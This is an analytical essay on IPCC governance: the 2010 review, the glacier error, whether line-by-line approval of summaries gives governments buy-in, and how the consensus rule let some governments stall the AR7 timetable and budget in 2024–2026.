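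The committee was similarly restrained about peer review. It wrote that the review of drafts would not be truly independent as long as the co-chairs, who are responsible for the report, also chose the review editors. It described two alternatives, a small expert group outside the writing process or an international scientific body, but recommended only that review editors fully use their existing authority.

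The InterAcademy committee called the IPCC's assessment process successful overall, but it did not test whether line-by-line approval made the summaries better or worse, or whether governments would have accepted them without it. Supporters therefore cannot claim that the review vindicated line-by-line approval.

### How governments replied

Member governments sent written comments before the next plenary. The IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010) includes five that arrived in October, from Belgium, Finland, Italy, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All five welcomed the review. Belgium, Finland and the United Kingdom did not comment on the recommendation about approval, and Italy said only that it could support agreed efforts to make the process more efficient.

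In a longer answer, New Zealand called approval "tedious" but thought some negotiation necessary, because in its experience scientists do not always write summaries that policymakers can understand. It said negotiation let governments ask for clearer text on the topics they needed, while the authors made sure the text stayed accurate. New Zealand suggested that a majority of the plenary might have to agree before a passage could be opened for negotiation. But it noted that all governments had to "own" the final text, and that a government that could no longer have its challenge heard would probably cause other problems.

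A majority rule like this would have made it harder for one or two countries to hold up a sentence that everyone else accepted. It would not have saved most of the 2014 section on international cooperation, because nearly every delegate in that contact group wanted cuts. New Zealand's objection to its own idea is the best argument in this exchange for consensus. A government that loses a vote on the wording can later disown the finding more easily than one that had the chance to object and did not press it.

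The IPCC's leaders said that when governments and authors disagreed about whether the summary matched the report, "the judgment of the authors determined the final wording", and they themselves suggested that the Panel might make this rule more explicit. The Panel did not do so, and the authors' final say remained a custom. The Panel did adopt a step that required no concession from governments. As the committee had recommended, the 2013 version of the procedures requires a final round of written government comments before the approval session.

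### From Busan to Kampala

The Panel met in Busan, South Korea, from 11 to 14 October 2010. IISD's *32nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-32)* (2010), the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the meeting, describes delegates as eager to act quickly but divided over management. It records no decision on the approval of summaries, although the subject was on a contact group's list of topics. Delegates agreed to some changes at once and sent the harder questions to four task groups. The Panel took most of its final decisions in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and in Kampala that November, and finished the work in Geneva in June 2012.

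| Recommendation | Busan, October 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written government comments before approval | No recorded decision | Adopted; line-by-line approval continued |
| Executive Committee with three independent members | Agreed to work towards a formal body | Created in Abu Dhabi, without the independent members |
| Elected Executive Director | Sent to a task group | Not adopted; a Secretary still heads the staff |
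| One term for the chair and co-chairs | Sent to a task group | Adopted, with room for exceptions |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Agreed in principle | Policy adopted in Abu Dhabi, rules for applying it in Kampala |
| Stricter rules on sources that are not peer-reviewed | Guidance adopted | Included in the revised procedures |
| Common language for uncertainty | Co-chairs asked to finish their guidance | Adopted in a modified form |
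| Stronger review editors | Strengthened through guidance and training | Adopted, but authors still answer every comment |
| Communications strategy | Sent to a task group | Adopted in Geneva |

The review committee had proposed an Executive Committee because the Panel met only about once a year and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings. Norway wanted a body that could make decisions immediately, and the United States cited the need to respond quickly in a crisis. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the Maldives and Niger warned against more bureaucracy. Governments split differently over the proposal to include independent members. The United Kingdom, France and Slovenia thought they would bring fresh insight, while the United States, Australia, Brazil, Belgium and others doubted that the Executive Committee needed them. The Panel created an Executive Committee of people who already lead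 the IPCC, so it can respond faster but lacks the outside members that the review had recommended for credibility.

The committee thought that 12 years, or two terms, was too long for a chair in such a fast-moving field. China replied that the existing limit of two terms suited developing countries and people who did not speak English as a first language. The United Kingdom and Switzerland answered that developing countries had enough talent to fill senior posts. The Panel decided in Busan that any new limit would apply only to later elections, so it could not affect Pachauri.

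Several governments also worried about who ran the discussion. Belgium and the United Kingdom had asked that nobody with a personal stake in the outcome lead it. In Busan, Hoesung Lee, then a vice-chair, chaired the plenary debate on terms of office in Pachauri's place. When Pachauri read out the names he had chosen for the task groups, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and Germany objected, and governments then volunteered to join the groups.

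The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had pointed to Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies, which the committee did not investigate. The committee recommended a policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, including the chair, co-chairs, lead authors, review editors and technical staff. It did not mention the government delegates who approve the summaries. Few delegates would have had a conflict under the committee's definition, which was usually financial, but Stavins's 2014 complaint about treaty negotiators concerned this omission.

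The committee's advice on uncertainty addressed a fault that governments had missed in line-by-line approval. The 2007 summary on impacts often attached "high confidence", meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to claims that rested on little evidence or were too vague to be wrong. One finding, given "very high confidence", was that nearly all European regions would be harmed by some future effects of climate change. The committee observed that the claim about African crop yields was arguably certain to be true because of the phrase "up to 50%". It blamed the authors' apparent wish to report high confidence and asked the Working Groups to say instead how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed.

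The co-chairs had begun revising the guidance before the review appeared. Thomas Stocker, co-chair of Working Group I, told delegates in Busan that the IPCC was already implementing five of the six recommendations on uncertainty. The new guidance kept the confidence scale but no longer tied it to numerical odds. Authors had to base their confidence ratings on the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement, and to leave a traceable account of their reasoning.

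The committee thought the existing rules on sources were adequate but poorly enforced. Authors already had to judge the quality of unpublished and non-peer-reviewed material, label it in the reference list and give the co-chairs a copy, but the committee found few such labels in the 2007 report. Banning such material would have removed much useful information. An analysis of the 2001 assessment found that peer-reviewed journals supplied 84 per cent of the references in the physical-science volume but only 36 per cent in the volume on cutting emissions. New Zealand pointed out that many Pacific studies exist only as reports to clients. The Panel continued to allow such sources and gave authors a list of questions about a document's credibility and how its writers had reached their conclusions. The revised procedures rule out blogs and social media, and generally exclude newspapers and magazines.

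### The error protocol

The IPCC's January 2010 statement on the glaciers appeared more than a month after the error was widely publicized. It did not say plainly that there was an error or whether a correction would follow. IPCC leaders blamed a vacant communications post and a breakdown in contact between the secretariat and the disbanded author groups of the 2007 report. The InterAcademy Council had to examine how the IPCC corrected published reports, but it made no separate recommendation for a correction procedure, beyond proposing that the Executive Committee approve minor corrections.

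The IPCC's own officers brought a draft protocol for handling errors to Busan. Its decision tree set out different steps depending on which part of a report contained the suspected error, and it included safeguards against bias. The Panel accepted the draft, subject to final changes, and asked the Bureau to ensure that the IPCC used it. IISD considered this perhaps the most important outcome of the meeting. Christopher Field told reporters that he would start work on the errors on his first morning back in the office. The Panel adopted the final version of the protocol in Abu Dhabi.

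Belgium had also asked for a public address where people could report suspected errors, like the one the Dutch auditors had provided, and for a way to correct summaries that governments had already approved. The second request matters because one government could delay the correction of a plain mistake if changing an approved sentence required another full negotiation.

### Which changes would have stopped the 2035 claim

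Stricter handling of sources had the best chance of catching the error. The chapter's WWF reference led back to a magazine article with no published study behind it, and the new questions about how a source reached its conclusions would have prompted an author to look. Excluding magazines would probably not have helped, because the chapter did not cite the magazine from which its authors seem to have copied the paragraph. Even before 2007, the IPCC required authors to check such sources, so the new guidance would have worked only if someone had enforced it.

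New Zealand proposed the more direct remedy of adding assistants to the chapter teams to check the references behind each statement. An assistant who had to find the study behind the date would almost certainly have discovered that there was none. Working Group II later recruited volunteer "chapter scientists" for its 2014 report.

More assertive review editors might also have caught the error. Sir Peter Williams, a member of the committee, told delegates in Busan that it had been avoidable, but that the relevant comments were three among 90,000. The Asia chapter's second draft had received 526 comments from experts and 145 from governments. Under the committee's proposal, editors would have picked out the most significant comments for a detailed reply. Hayley Fowler's would probably have qualified, because she named studies that contradicted the text. David Saltz's one-line remark about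 the inconsistent figures might not have, because a hurried editor could have classed it as editorial, and the committee wanted to exempt authors from answering editorial comments in writing.

The advice on uncertainty would have helped if the authors had followed it honestly. They had called the disappearance of the glaciers by 2035 very likely based on one report. If they had been required to state the amount of evidence, they would have had to write "limited", and a traceable account would have shown reviewers where the date came from. The committee also suggested, but did not formally recommend, recruiting reviewers from other Working Groups, which might have put the paragraph in front of a glaciologist.

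The management reforms could only have limited the damage. With an Executive Committee, a communications strategy and an error protocol, the IPCC would have admitted the error sooner and more clearly in the winter of 2009–2010. The review committee's ideas about approval would have made no difference, because the sentence with the date was in a chapter, not the summary.

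## What governments' approval has secured in climate policy

If approval does little for a summary's accuracy, the case for it rests mainly on governments' commitment. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) make the strongest form of that case in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief that compares the IPCC with the new UN panel on AI. They write that line-by-line approval "ensures political buy-in from all 195 participating governments".

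Defenders of approval use "buy-in" to mean four things. It can mean that officials learn the science because they have to work through it, that governments stop disputing findings they have approved, that negotiators and judges use the text as common ground, or that governments act on the findings, for example by cutting emissions. Approval could achieve the first three without the fourth.

### What officials learn

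The best evidence on how governments learn from the IPCC comes from people who have worked in it or studied it. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) gathered their views in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* to help design a panel on antimicrobial resistance. One researcher told them that commenting on drafts builds a government's competence and already gives it a sense of "ownership" of the result. Some national officials who handle IPCC business run seminars across their governments, and the headline statements from an approved summary are easy to pass on to ministers. Countries that cannot afford large assessments of their own rely on IPCC reports to set priorities and prepare for negotiations.

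These benefits are unevenly spread because most governments say little in approval sessions. The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel, but when a session overruns, some of them have to leave before the last night, when governments settle much of the hardest text.

Much of the learning happens before approval. Officials read and discuss drafts during the written review, which is when India asked for the source of the glacier claim in 2006. Some people at the roundtables thought that approving the outline and reviewing the drafts would be enough to create buy-in. The researcher Kari De Pryck suggested that authors could then have the "last word in terms of recommendations". These are the informed opinions of a small group. Only 14 of the 28 people Hughes and colleagues invited took part, and the study did not measure what officials knew before and after a session.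 These opinions still suggest that governments could keep most of the educational benefit without negotiating every line.

### Whether approval ends disputes

According to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), governments and authors agree on an official view of climate change when they approve a summary, and delegates to the UN climate talks usually do not question it. This is plausible because those talks also run by consensus, and a delegate who disputes a finding can expect others to point out that the delegate's own government agreed to it.

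The most public test came at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and IPCC members approved the report's summary in early October 2018. According to an AFP story carried by BSS, the Bangladeshi news agency, its main conclusion was that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by nearly half within 12 years to stay within 1.5°C.

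On 8 December the conference's scientific advisory body had to agree on a response. Its chair, the French negotiator Paul Watkinson, proposed text in which the body "noted" the report and "welcomed" the experts' efforts. The Maldives, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, wanted the body to welcome the report itself. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) lists the European Union, Norway, Canada, Ghana and Argentina among the supporters, along with groups of Latin American countries and least developed countries. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed the change, and the United States said it was ready to accept the chair's text.

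REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) reproduces the statements. The Maldives noted that governments had already accepted the report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, and found it incomprehensible that they could not now welcome it. The American delegate replied that accepting the report and approving its summary did "not imply endorsement of the specific findings". The United States had put this on record at the IPCC plenary on 6 October. A State Department spokesman, quoted in The Week's *The U.S. joined with Russia and Saudi Arabia*, said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement".

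The American position was defensible under the IPCC's rules, because neither acceptance nor approval requires a government to adopt the findings as its own. The Maldives could make its argument only because governments had endorsed the report two months earlier, but the argument did not persuade any of the four governments.

However, none of the four delegations, from the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, disputed a particular finding in their statements. The Russian delegate welcomed the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report. The Saudi delegate made the procedural point that the island states had offered a counter-proposal without formally objecting to the chair's draft. The Katowice episode is consistent with the claim that delegates rarely reopen approved science, but it contradicts the stronger claim that approval makes governments ready to build on that science,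 at least when a report threatens their interests. REDD-Monitor noted that the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were the three largest oil producers and Kuwait the tenth.

Supporters of the report also contributed to the outcome. After an hour of talks, Watkinson proposed dropping the sentence that noted the report and welcoming only the experts' efforts. The European Union, the Maldives, Ethiopia and a group of Latin American countries refused. With no consensus, the item passed automatically to the next session, in June 2019.

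### What negotiators use

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. The UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty the same year, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. Hughes and colleagues treat the convention as a measure of the IPCC's success, though they allow that the panel may not have been its main cause. The short time between these events supports their view that a shared account of the science was valuable. It is weaker evidence that government approval mattered, because governments began negotiating even though they had barely managed to agree on a synthesis of the assessment's reports in August 1990.

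Later agreements refer to the IPCC by name. In Cancún in 2010, governments wrote that deep cuts in emissions were required according to science, "as documented in the Fourth Assessment Report", to keep warming below 2°C. The Paris Agreement made IPCC reports a formal source of the best available science for the global stocktake, a review of countries' collective progress held every five years.

Scientists informed the choice of the 2°C limit, but governments made it and later described it as a scientific requirement in the Cancún text. *Science as a "fixed point"?* (Lahn and Sundqvist, 2016) reports that some early climate models gave 2°C as the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Economists then used the figure as a convenient scenario. The IPCC assessed the damage from several levels of warming in 1995, and the European Union chose 2°C as its target.

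Negotiators also influence the IPCC, and much of what they take from it answers questions they asked. According to *The Politics of Approval*, 1.5°C had received little scientific attention before Paris, and the IPCC's special report on it made it an established subject of both research and negotiation. An earlier special report, on land use and forests (2000), supplied methods for carrying out parts of the Kyoto Protocol that governments had agreed to for political and economic reasons. Its approval session became an extension of the treaty talks.

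The clearest case of a single IPCC finding entering the negotiations was a table on page 776 of the 2007 volume on cutting emissions, in a chapter that governments had accepted but never approved line by line. Under the strictest of the table's three limits on greenhouse gas concentrations, which negotiators associated with 2°C of warming, developed countries would have to cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Developing countries would need a "substantial deviation" from their expected emissions, which the table did not quantify.

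At the climate conference in Bali in December 2007, the European Union and the developing countries both wanted these figures to anchor the next two years of negotiations. The EU had already promised a 20 per cent cut, or 30 per cent if others made comparable efforts, and wanted to push the United States. Developing countries wanted deep cuts from all rich countries. The United States resisted, and the conference decision mentioned the table only in a footnote. Negotiators still came to call it the "Bali Box".

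The agreement did not last. In 2008 Michel den Elzen and Niklas Höhne, who had compiled the table, published the missing range for developing countries. If rich countries cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent, developing countries would have to keep theirs 15 to 30 per cent below expected levels. The EU adopted that range as its position in March 2009. At a briefing the same month, delegates from India, Bolivia and other countries questioned the new range, the method behind the original one, and Höhne's motives. Den Elzen and Höhne had combined studies that used different and partly incompatible principles of fairness, and had left out some proposals as politically unrealistic. The IPCC's next assessment did not update the table.

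Lahn and Sundqvist conclude that negotiators stopped seeing the numbers as scientific and began seeing them as political once the numbers challenged the treaty's existing division between rich and poor countries. If so, approval might protect a finding mainly by removing in advance whatever would upset the established bargain. Governments did this in Berlin in 2014, when they deleted the figures that grouped countries by income.

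The table still had effects outside the talks. In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020, instead of the planned 17 per cent. It cited the table's range of 25 to 40 per cent as the norm in climate science and international policy. The judges, like the negotiators in Bali, used the table without needing governments to go through its wording.

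In the 2013 physical-science summary, the passage on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions grew longer during approval. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, credits that assessment with bringing the "carbon budget" to prominence. Policy debate shifted from the best rate of emissions towards a fixed total that the world must not exceed. Approval did not prevent that shift and may have helped it, since any government could quote an agreed statement of the underlying finding. But the idea is also simple and easy to remember, and it might have spread just as far from a chapter of the full report.

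### The International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges said they would rely "primarily on the IPCC reports, which participants agree constitute the best available science", referring to the states and organisations that made submissions in the case. All four governments that had refused to welcome the 1.5°C report took part in the hearings in December 2024. The Court did not record what each of them said about the IPCC, so its remark is good evidence that the reports were generally undisputed, but weaker evidence of any one country's position.

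The judges relied on the IPCC's findings because participants accepted them in court. Their account of the science does not mention that governments approve the summaries. Approval may still have helped, because a state that had agreed to the 2023 summary would have found it awkward to call the science unsound a year later. A simpler explanation for the states' acceptance is that the evidence was strong and they had no credible alternative to offer. Carbon Brief's *What the world court's landmark opinion means for climate change* (2025) reports that the judges also sought help from scientists, meeting privately in November 2024 with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists.

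The Court's citations show how little the distinction between approved and unapproved text mattered to it.

| What the Court cited | Source | How governments had endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming" | Summary of the 2023 Synthesis Report | Approved line by line |
| Climate change has "disproportionately affected" vulnerable communities that contributed least to it | Longer part of the 2023 Synthesis Report | Adopted section by section |
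| Developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4% | 2022 volume on cutting emissions | Accepted without discussion of its lines |
| Warming of 1.5°C "is not considered 'safe' for most nations" | Chapter 5 of the 2018 special report | Accepted without discussion of its lines |

The third row contains the kind of comparison that governments kept out of the summary in Berlin, and the fourth comes from the report they could not agree to welcome in Katowice. The Court seems to have been satisfied by acceptance of the whole volume, or simply by the IPCC's reputation.

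The opinion also gives governments that fear being held responsible for their emissions more reason to fight over the wording of the next summary they approve. The judges held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this standard is stricter where generally recognised evidence makes such harm highly probable. They called IPCC reports "comprehensive and authoritative restatements" of that evidence at the time of publication. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but lawyers can use it in other cases.

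### Whether governments act

The evidence is weakest that approval has led governments to act. The 2023 summary, as the Court cites it, estimates that about 42 per cent of cumulative human emissions occurred between 1990 and 2019, after the IPCC had begun to report. Annual greenhouse gas emissions were higher in 2010–2019 than in any earlier decade. Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, but approving a finding does not commit a government to a policy that fits it.

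Governments' agreement about the cause of warming did not settle who should pay to stop it. US delegates helped approve the IPCC's 1995 summaries, and President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. Opposition in the Senate centred on the treaty's lack of emissions limits for China, India and other large developing countries, and President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

American participation in the IPCC has depended on who is in office. The first Trump administration cut US funding for the IPCC in 2017, and other countries gave more to make up for it. The administration still took part, and approved the 1.5°C summary with the disclaimer it repeated in Katowice. US delegates also helped approve the 2023 Synthesis Report under President Biden.

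The second Trump administration stopped taking part in the IPCC before it announced a withdrawal. Carbon Brief reports that US officials were refused permission to travel to the March 2025 plenary in Hangzhou. NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported Working Group III and abolished the post of its chief scientist, Kate Calvin, a co-chair of the group. The government paid nothing into the IPCC's budget that year. American universities have since raised money for US authors' travel, which governments normally cover.

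The United States formally announced its withdrawal from the IPCC in a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum directs agencies to withdraw from the listed bodies "as soon as possible" on the grounds that membership is contrary to American interests. It lists the IPCC among the non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it, and the climate convention among the UN bodies. It does not dispute any IPCC finding. Nor does it take the United States out of the UN or the WMO, so a future administration could send delegates to the IPCC again without applying to rejoin. Leaving the climate convention is more formal. Withdrawal takes effect a year after written notice, and lawyers disagree about whether the United States would need a new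 Senate vote to return.

The US government's approval of the text in 2023 thus did not keep it taking part in 2025. Other governments and courts can still quote the text it agreed to, and the International Court did so four months after the first plenary the United States missed. This benefit is real but limited, because a government that withdraws faces no penalty for ignoring a text it once approved. Skea responded to the withdrawal by saying that the panel would continue to decide by consensus and concentrate on delivering its reports, although its members have struggled to agree on when those reports are due.

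### Separating approval from the science

Governments have approved the summaries of every full IPCC assessment, so there is no climate policy made without approved summaries to use as a comparison. Over the same period, the evidence for human-caused warming became much stronger, the effects of warming became easier to see, and campaigners and journalists spread the findings. Any of these could explain why delegates rarely dispute the basic science.

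Approval may also be a result of governments' commitment to climate policy rather than its source. Many of the governments that approve summaries also negotiate climate treaties, often through the same people. Mohammad Al Sabban represented Saudi Arabia in both settings, and Ayman Shasly has done so since. Governments that are ready to negotiate may be more willing to agree on a summary.

Researchers could still narrow the question by comparing findings that governments approved with similar ones that stayed in the chapters, and counting how often negotiators, ministries and courts later cited each kind and how often governments challenged them. The carbon budget and the Bali Box are one such pair. The carbon budget, which governments had discussed at length, spread widely. India and Bolivia attacked the Bali Box, which governments had never discussed line by line, within two years. But the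 Bali Box was about sharing the burden between rich and poor countries, which governments would have fought over in any document, so a fair comparison would need many pairs matched by subject.

Findings that governments deleted at the last minute would be especially useful, because the authors had already judged them important enough for a summary. The figures cut in Berlin appeared in *Science* a few months later, so researchers can trace their later use. The comparison is still imperfect, because governments delete the findings they consider most awkward and would probably have avoided citing them even if they had stayed in.

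Differences between countries could also test whether approval itself creates commitment. If it does, governments whose delegates stayed to the end should cite the summary more and challenge it less than similar governments that sent nobody or whose delegates left early. Wealth and expertise would distort a simple comparison. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying changes in trust fund support, which alter who can attend for reasons that have little to do with a country's views on climate. They could also compare the IPCC with assessments that lack line-by-line approval, such as those under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, if they allow for the differences between the problems assessed.

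If governments cite chapter findings as readily as approved ones, and challenge them no more often, that would count strongly against line-by-line approval. It would suggest that scientific quality, written review and acceptance of the full report already secure most of the government support that advocates of line-by-line approval credit to the final session.

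## How the consensus rule lets a few governments block work

Governments also decide by consensus which reports the IPCC writes, when it publishes them and how much it may spend. Since January 2024 they have failed to agree on publication dates for the three main volumes of AR7, and in October 2026 they could not agree on a budget either.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

Under consensus, the chair puts a proposal to the meeting and declares it agreed, without a vote, if nobody maintains an objection. A single government can therefore block a proposal, as it could under unanimity. Under majority voting, it would lose if enough others supported the proposal. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, whereas under consensus a government that merely dislikes a proposal can stay silent and let it through, and an absent government cannot object.

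To block work, a government has to object, keep objecting while other delegations press for a compromise, and stay until the end. The February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* (2025), and many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave. The remaining governments made the final decisions.

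In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget*, Daniela Schmidt, a former coordinating lead author, says the IPCC has "always worked by unanimous agreement" and suggests it may be time "to declare that most agree and who blocks". Principle 10 already allows something like this for the text of a report, since the meeting can record differing views and move on. The footnote on Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's objection in Madrid, for example, left the disputed sentence in place. But recording dissent does not settle a date. If a footnote recorded that some governments would prefer 2029, authors would still not know when to finish their drafts.

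Principle 10 refers procedural disputes to the WMO's general regulations, and WMO bodies can decide by vote. The Panel could therefore arguably have voted on the schedule, though a government that expected to lose would probably deny that the question was merely procedural. Instead, the Panel has held six plenaries without deciding on one. One likely reason is that a defeated government could obstruct the work later, when governments approve the summaries line by line. New Zealand gave a similar warning in 2010 about majority votes on which passages to reopen.

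### Control before there is a text

Governments choose which reports the IPCC will produce at the start of an assessment cycle. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024), delegates in Istanbul worked through the last night to agree on three Working Group volumes, a Synthesis Report, a special report on cities, two methodology reports, and a revision of the technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation.

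Governments then negotiate what each report will cover. In Hangzhou they disagreed over the content of a methodology report on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and they compromised only in Lima in October 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. There are no findings to dispute at this stage, but a subject that governments leave out of the outline is much harder for authors to assess later.

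The consensus rule does not let a government veto another government's author nominees. A government can only reduce its own country's share of candidates, as the United States did for AR7.

Without an agreed schedule, authors do not know when governments will review their drafts, and without a budget the IPCC cannot pay for meetings. Øvrebø (2026) writes in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, a report for the Norwegian climate news site Energi og Klima, that in earlier cycles governments routinely followed the scheduling advice of the scientists leading the work. The scientists leading AR7 recommend publishing all three volumes in 2028. The consensus rule has not changed since the earlier cycles, but some governments are now willing to use it to block the scientists' schedule.

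### Six plenaries and four options

The dispute is over whether the three volumes should be ready in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake. The technical phase ends in June 2028, and the stocktake itself concludes that November at COP33, the UN climate conference. Governments failed to agree at meetings in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. Jim Skea told McSweeney that the Bangkok meeting, in March 2026, was "frustrating and disappointing" and had produced "minimal outcomes".

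The sixth attempt took place in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. Bomzan (2026) describes it in detail in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to the governments that want more time. Skea opened with a paper that set out three timetables, two from the co-chairs and one based on submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. He also reported a proposal from Antigua and Barbuda to publish all three volumes between February and April 2028. India objected that labelling the options by their sponsors was unfair to governments that had commented only on parts of them.

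Skea set up a contact group on the second day. It first worked past its allotted time on the day before the session was due to end, when seven options emerged. Delegates cut them to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Volumes ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
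| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Option 1 has the same dates as the co-chairs' latest proposal, and option 3 matches the timetable based on the Saudi and Indian submissions. All four options would deliver the physical science volume by May 2028, so the argument was about the other two volumes, which would appear nine or ten months later under option 3 than under option 1.

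None of the four schedules would deliver those two volumes before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Only Antigua and Barbuda's proposal would have done so, and it was dropped before the week ended. In Sofia in 2024, governments had called for all three volumes before that date, but by October 2026 Skea conceded in a paper that this no longer looked feasible. Supporters of an early schedule had therefore lost part of what they wanted before any schedule was agreed.

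### The argument for 2028

The Alliance of Small Island States, the least developed countries and many developed countries want the reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). The stocktake is meant to guide national emissions targets and climate finance. If the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions come out in 2029, governments will have to rely on the IPCC's 2022 versions for the stocktake.

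Carbon Brief's *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report* quotes Friederike Otto, a climate scientist and AR6 author, who thinks these two volumes are "really needed" before the stocktake. It also summarises an argument that a stocktake without the IPCC's input "may lack essential southern perspective", although the main objection to a fast schedule is that it would itself leave out southern perspectives. Skea's paper raised the risks that waiting would cause authors to drop out and the literature they assess to go out of date, but Russia considered both risks minimal.

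### The argument for more time

India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China have all resisted the 2028 schedule. In Addis Ababa, India said its position came from "profound concerns over the meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities". Kenya also put the representation of developing countries first. Saudi Arabia cited practical difficulties, including overlapping reviews, approval sessions close together, competing meetings in the UN climate talks, and too few government staff.

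The IPCC's record gives good support to the concern about staff. Option 1 would require governments to review three long volumes and approve three summaries between May and September 2028, and many governments send one delegate to an approval session. Option 3 would spread the approvals over 14 months. The Bureau chose the authors in August 2025, and option 3 would also give them up to 47 months to finish, compared with 37 under option 1.

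The objectors can also fairly ask, on principle, why the date of a political review should set the pace of a scientific one. India argued that the IPCC's work goes beyond serving "particular climate governance processes". The governments that want to wait are not breaking a promise, because the Panel has never agreed to fit its cycles to the stocktake. In 2017 it considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update in between, or keeping seven years and writing special reports for the stocktake, but the task group studying these options deadlocked.

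Some of their opponents doubt that this is the real reason. Three delegates told Climate Home, in a report that the Pacific news service PINA republished, that China and some other richer developing nations wanted the reports kept out of the stocktake. The delegates thought these governments feared pressure to cut emissions. They spoke anonymously and were parties to the dispute, so their account is weak evidence of motive. Saudi Arabia has an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new volume on cutting emissions, but that interest does not explain Kenya's position.

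A stronger argument against the objectors is that the least developed countries, whose governments have the least capacity to review the reports, want them early. They evidently prefer a rushed review to a late report. This doesn't fully answer India's concern, which was about scientists as well as officials. But the Panel could also address the shortage of staff by paying for more help with reviews, or by adopting option 2, under which only the volume on cutting emissions would be delayed until after COP33.

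### Withholding a finding without editing it

Whatever the objectors' motives, if the volume on cutting emissions appears in July 2029, its findings will be missing from the stocktake negotiations in November 2028, just as if governments had deleted them. The authors' right to refuse a misleading sentence does not protect against this kind of delay.

Delaying a volume also holds back more than deleting material from its summary. When governments removed the country figures from the summary in Berlin, the findings stayed in the chapters, which a delay would hold back too. The underlying studies would remain available in journals, but negotiators would lack the authors' judgement of which results are solid, and they could not point to a text that all governments had endorsed.

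Delay is also easier to defend in public than deletion. A government that wants to delete a sentence has to identify it, and the authors can answer that the evidence supports it. A government that asks for more time can cite thoroughness and fairness, which everyone in the room values. It does not need to win the argument, because every meeting without a decision brings the stocktake closer.

IPCC authors can reduce the effect of a block by continuing to write. Elin Lerum Boasson, a lead author of the volume on cutting emissions, told Energi og Klima's *Økt usikkerhet* that the teams had finished first drafts of all 15 chapters. According to EconoTimes' *IPCC Chair Plans New Talks After Climate Report Timetable Stalls* (2026), 117 scientists working on AR7 wrote "we will keep working" in an open letter to governments published on 19 October. They asked for the reports before the stocktake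 concludes. But only governments can approve the summaries and accept the volumes.

### A budget without a schedule

Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session on Friday evening, after it ran past its closing time and some delegations had left. He called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and said smaller countries needed a full chance to take part when talks resumed.

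Governments also failed to agree on a budget, because much of the cost depends on the schedule of reviews and meetings. Carbon Brief described the result as a "serious funding crisis" for the IPCC, which had already lost its American contributions. The lack of a budget raised particular concern about travel money for authors from poorer countries, and so threatened the participation that the objectors said they wanted to protect.

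Governments met again online from 1 December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, an AFP story, puts it at about 10 million Swiss francs. A French diplomatic source told AFP that the governments opposed to a 2028 schedule first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, but gave way when countries from five continents opposed them and China changed its position. France is a party to the dispute, so this account may favour its side. If it is accurate, it also shows how a block can fail under consensus. The objectors could still have refused, but without China they would have taken the blame for stopping the work almost alone.

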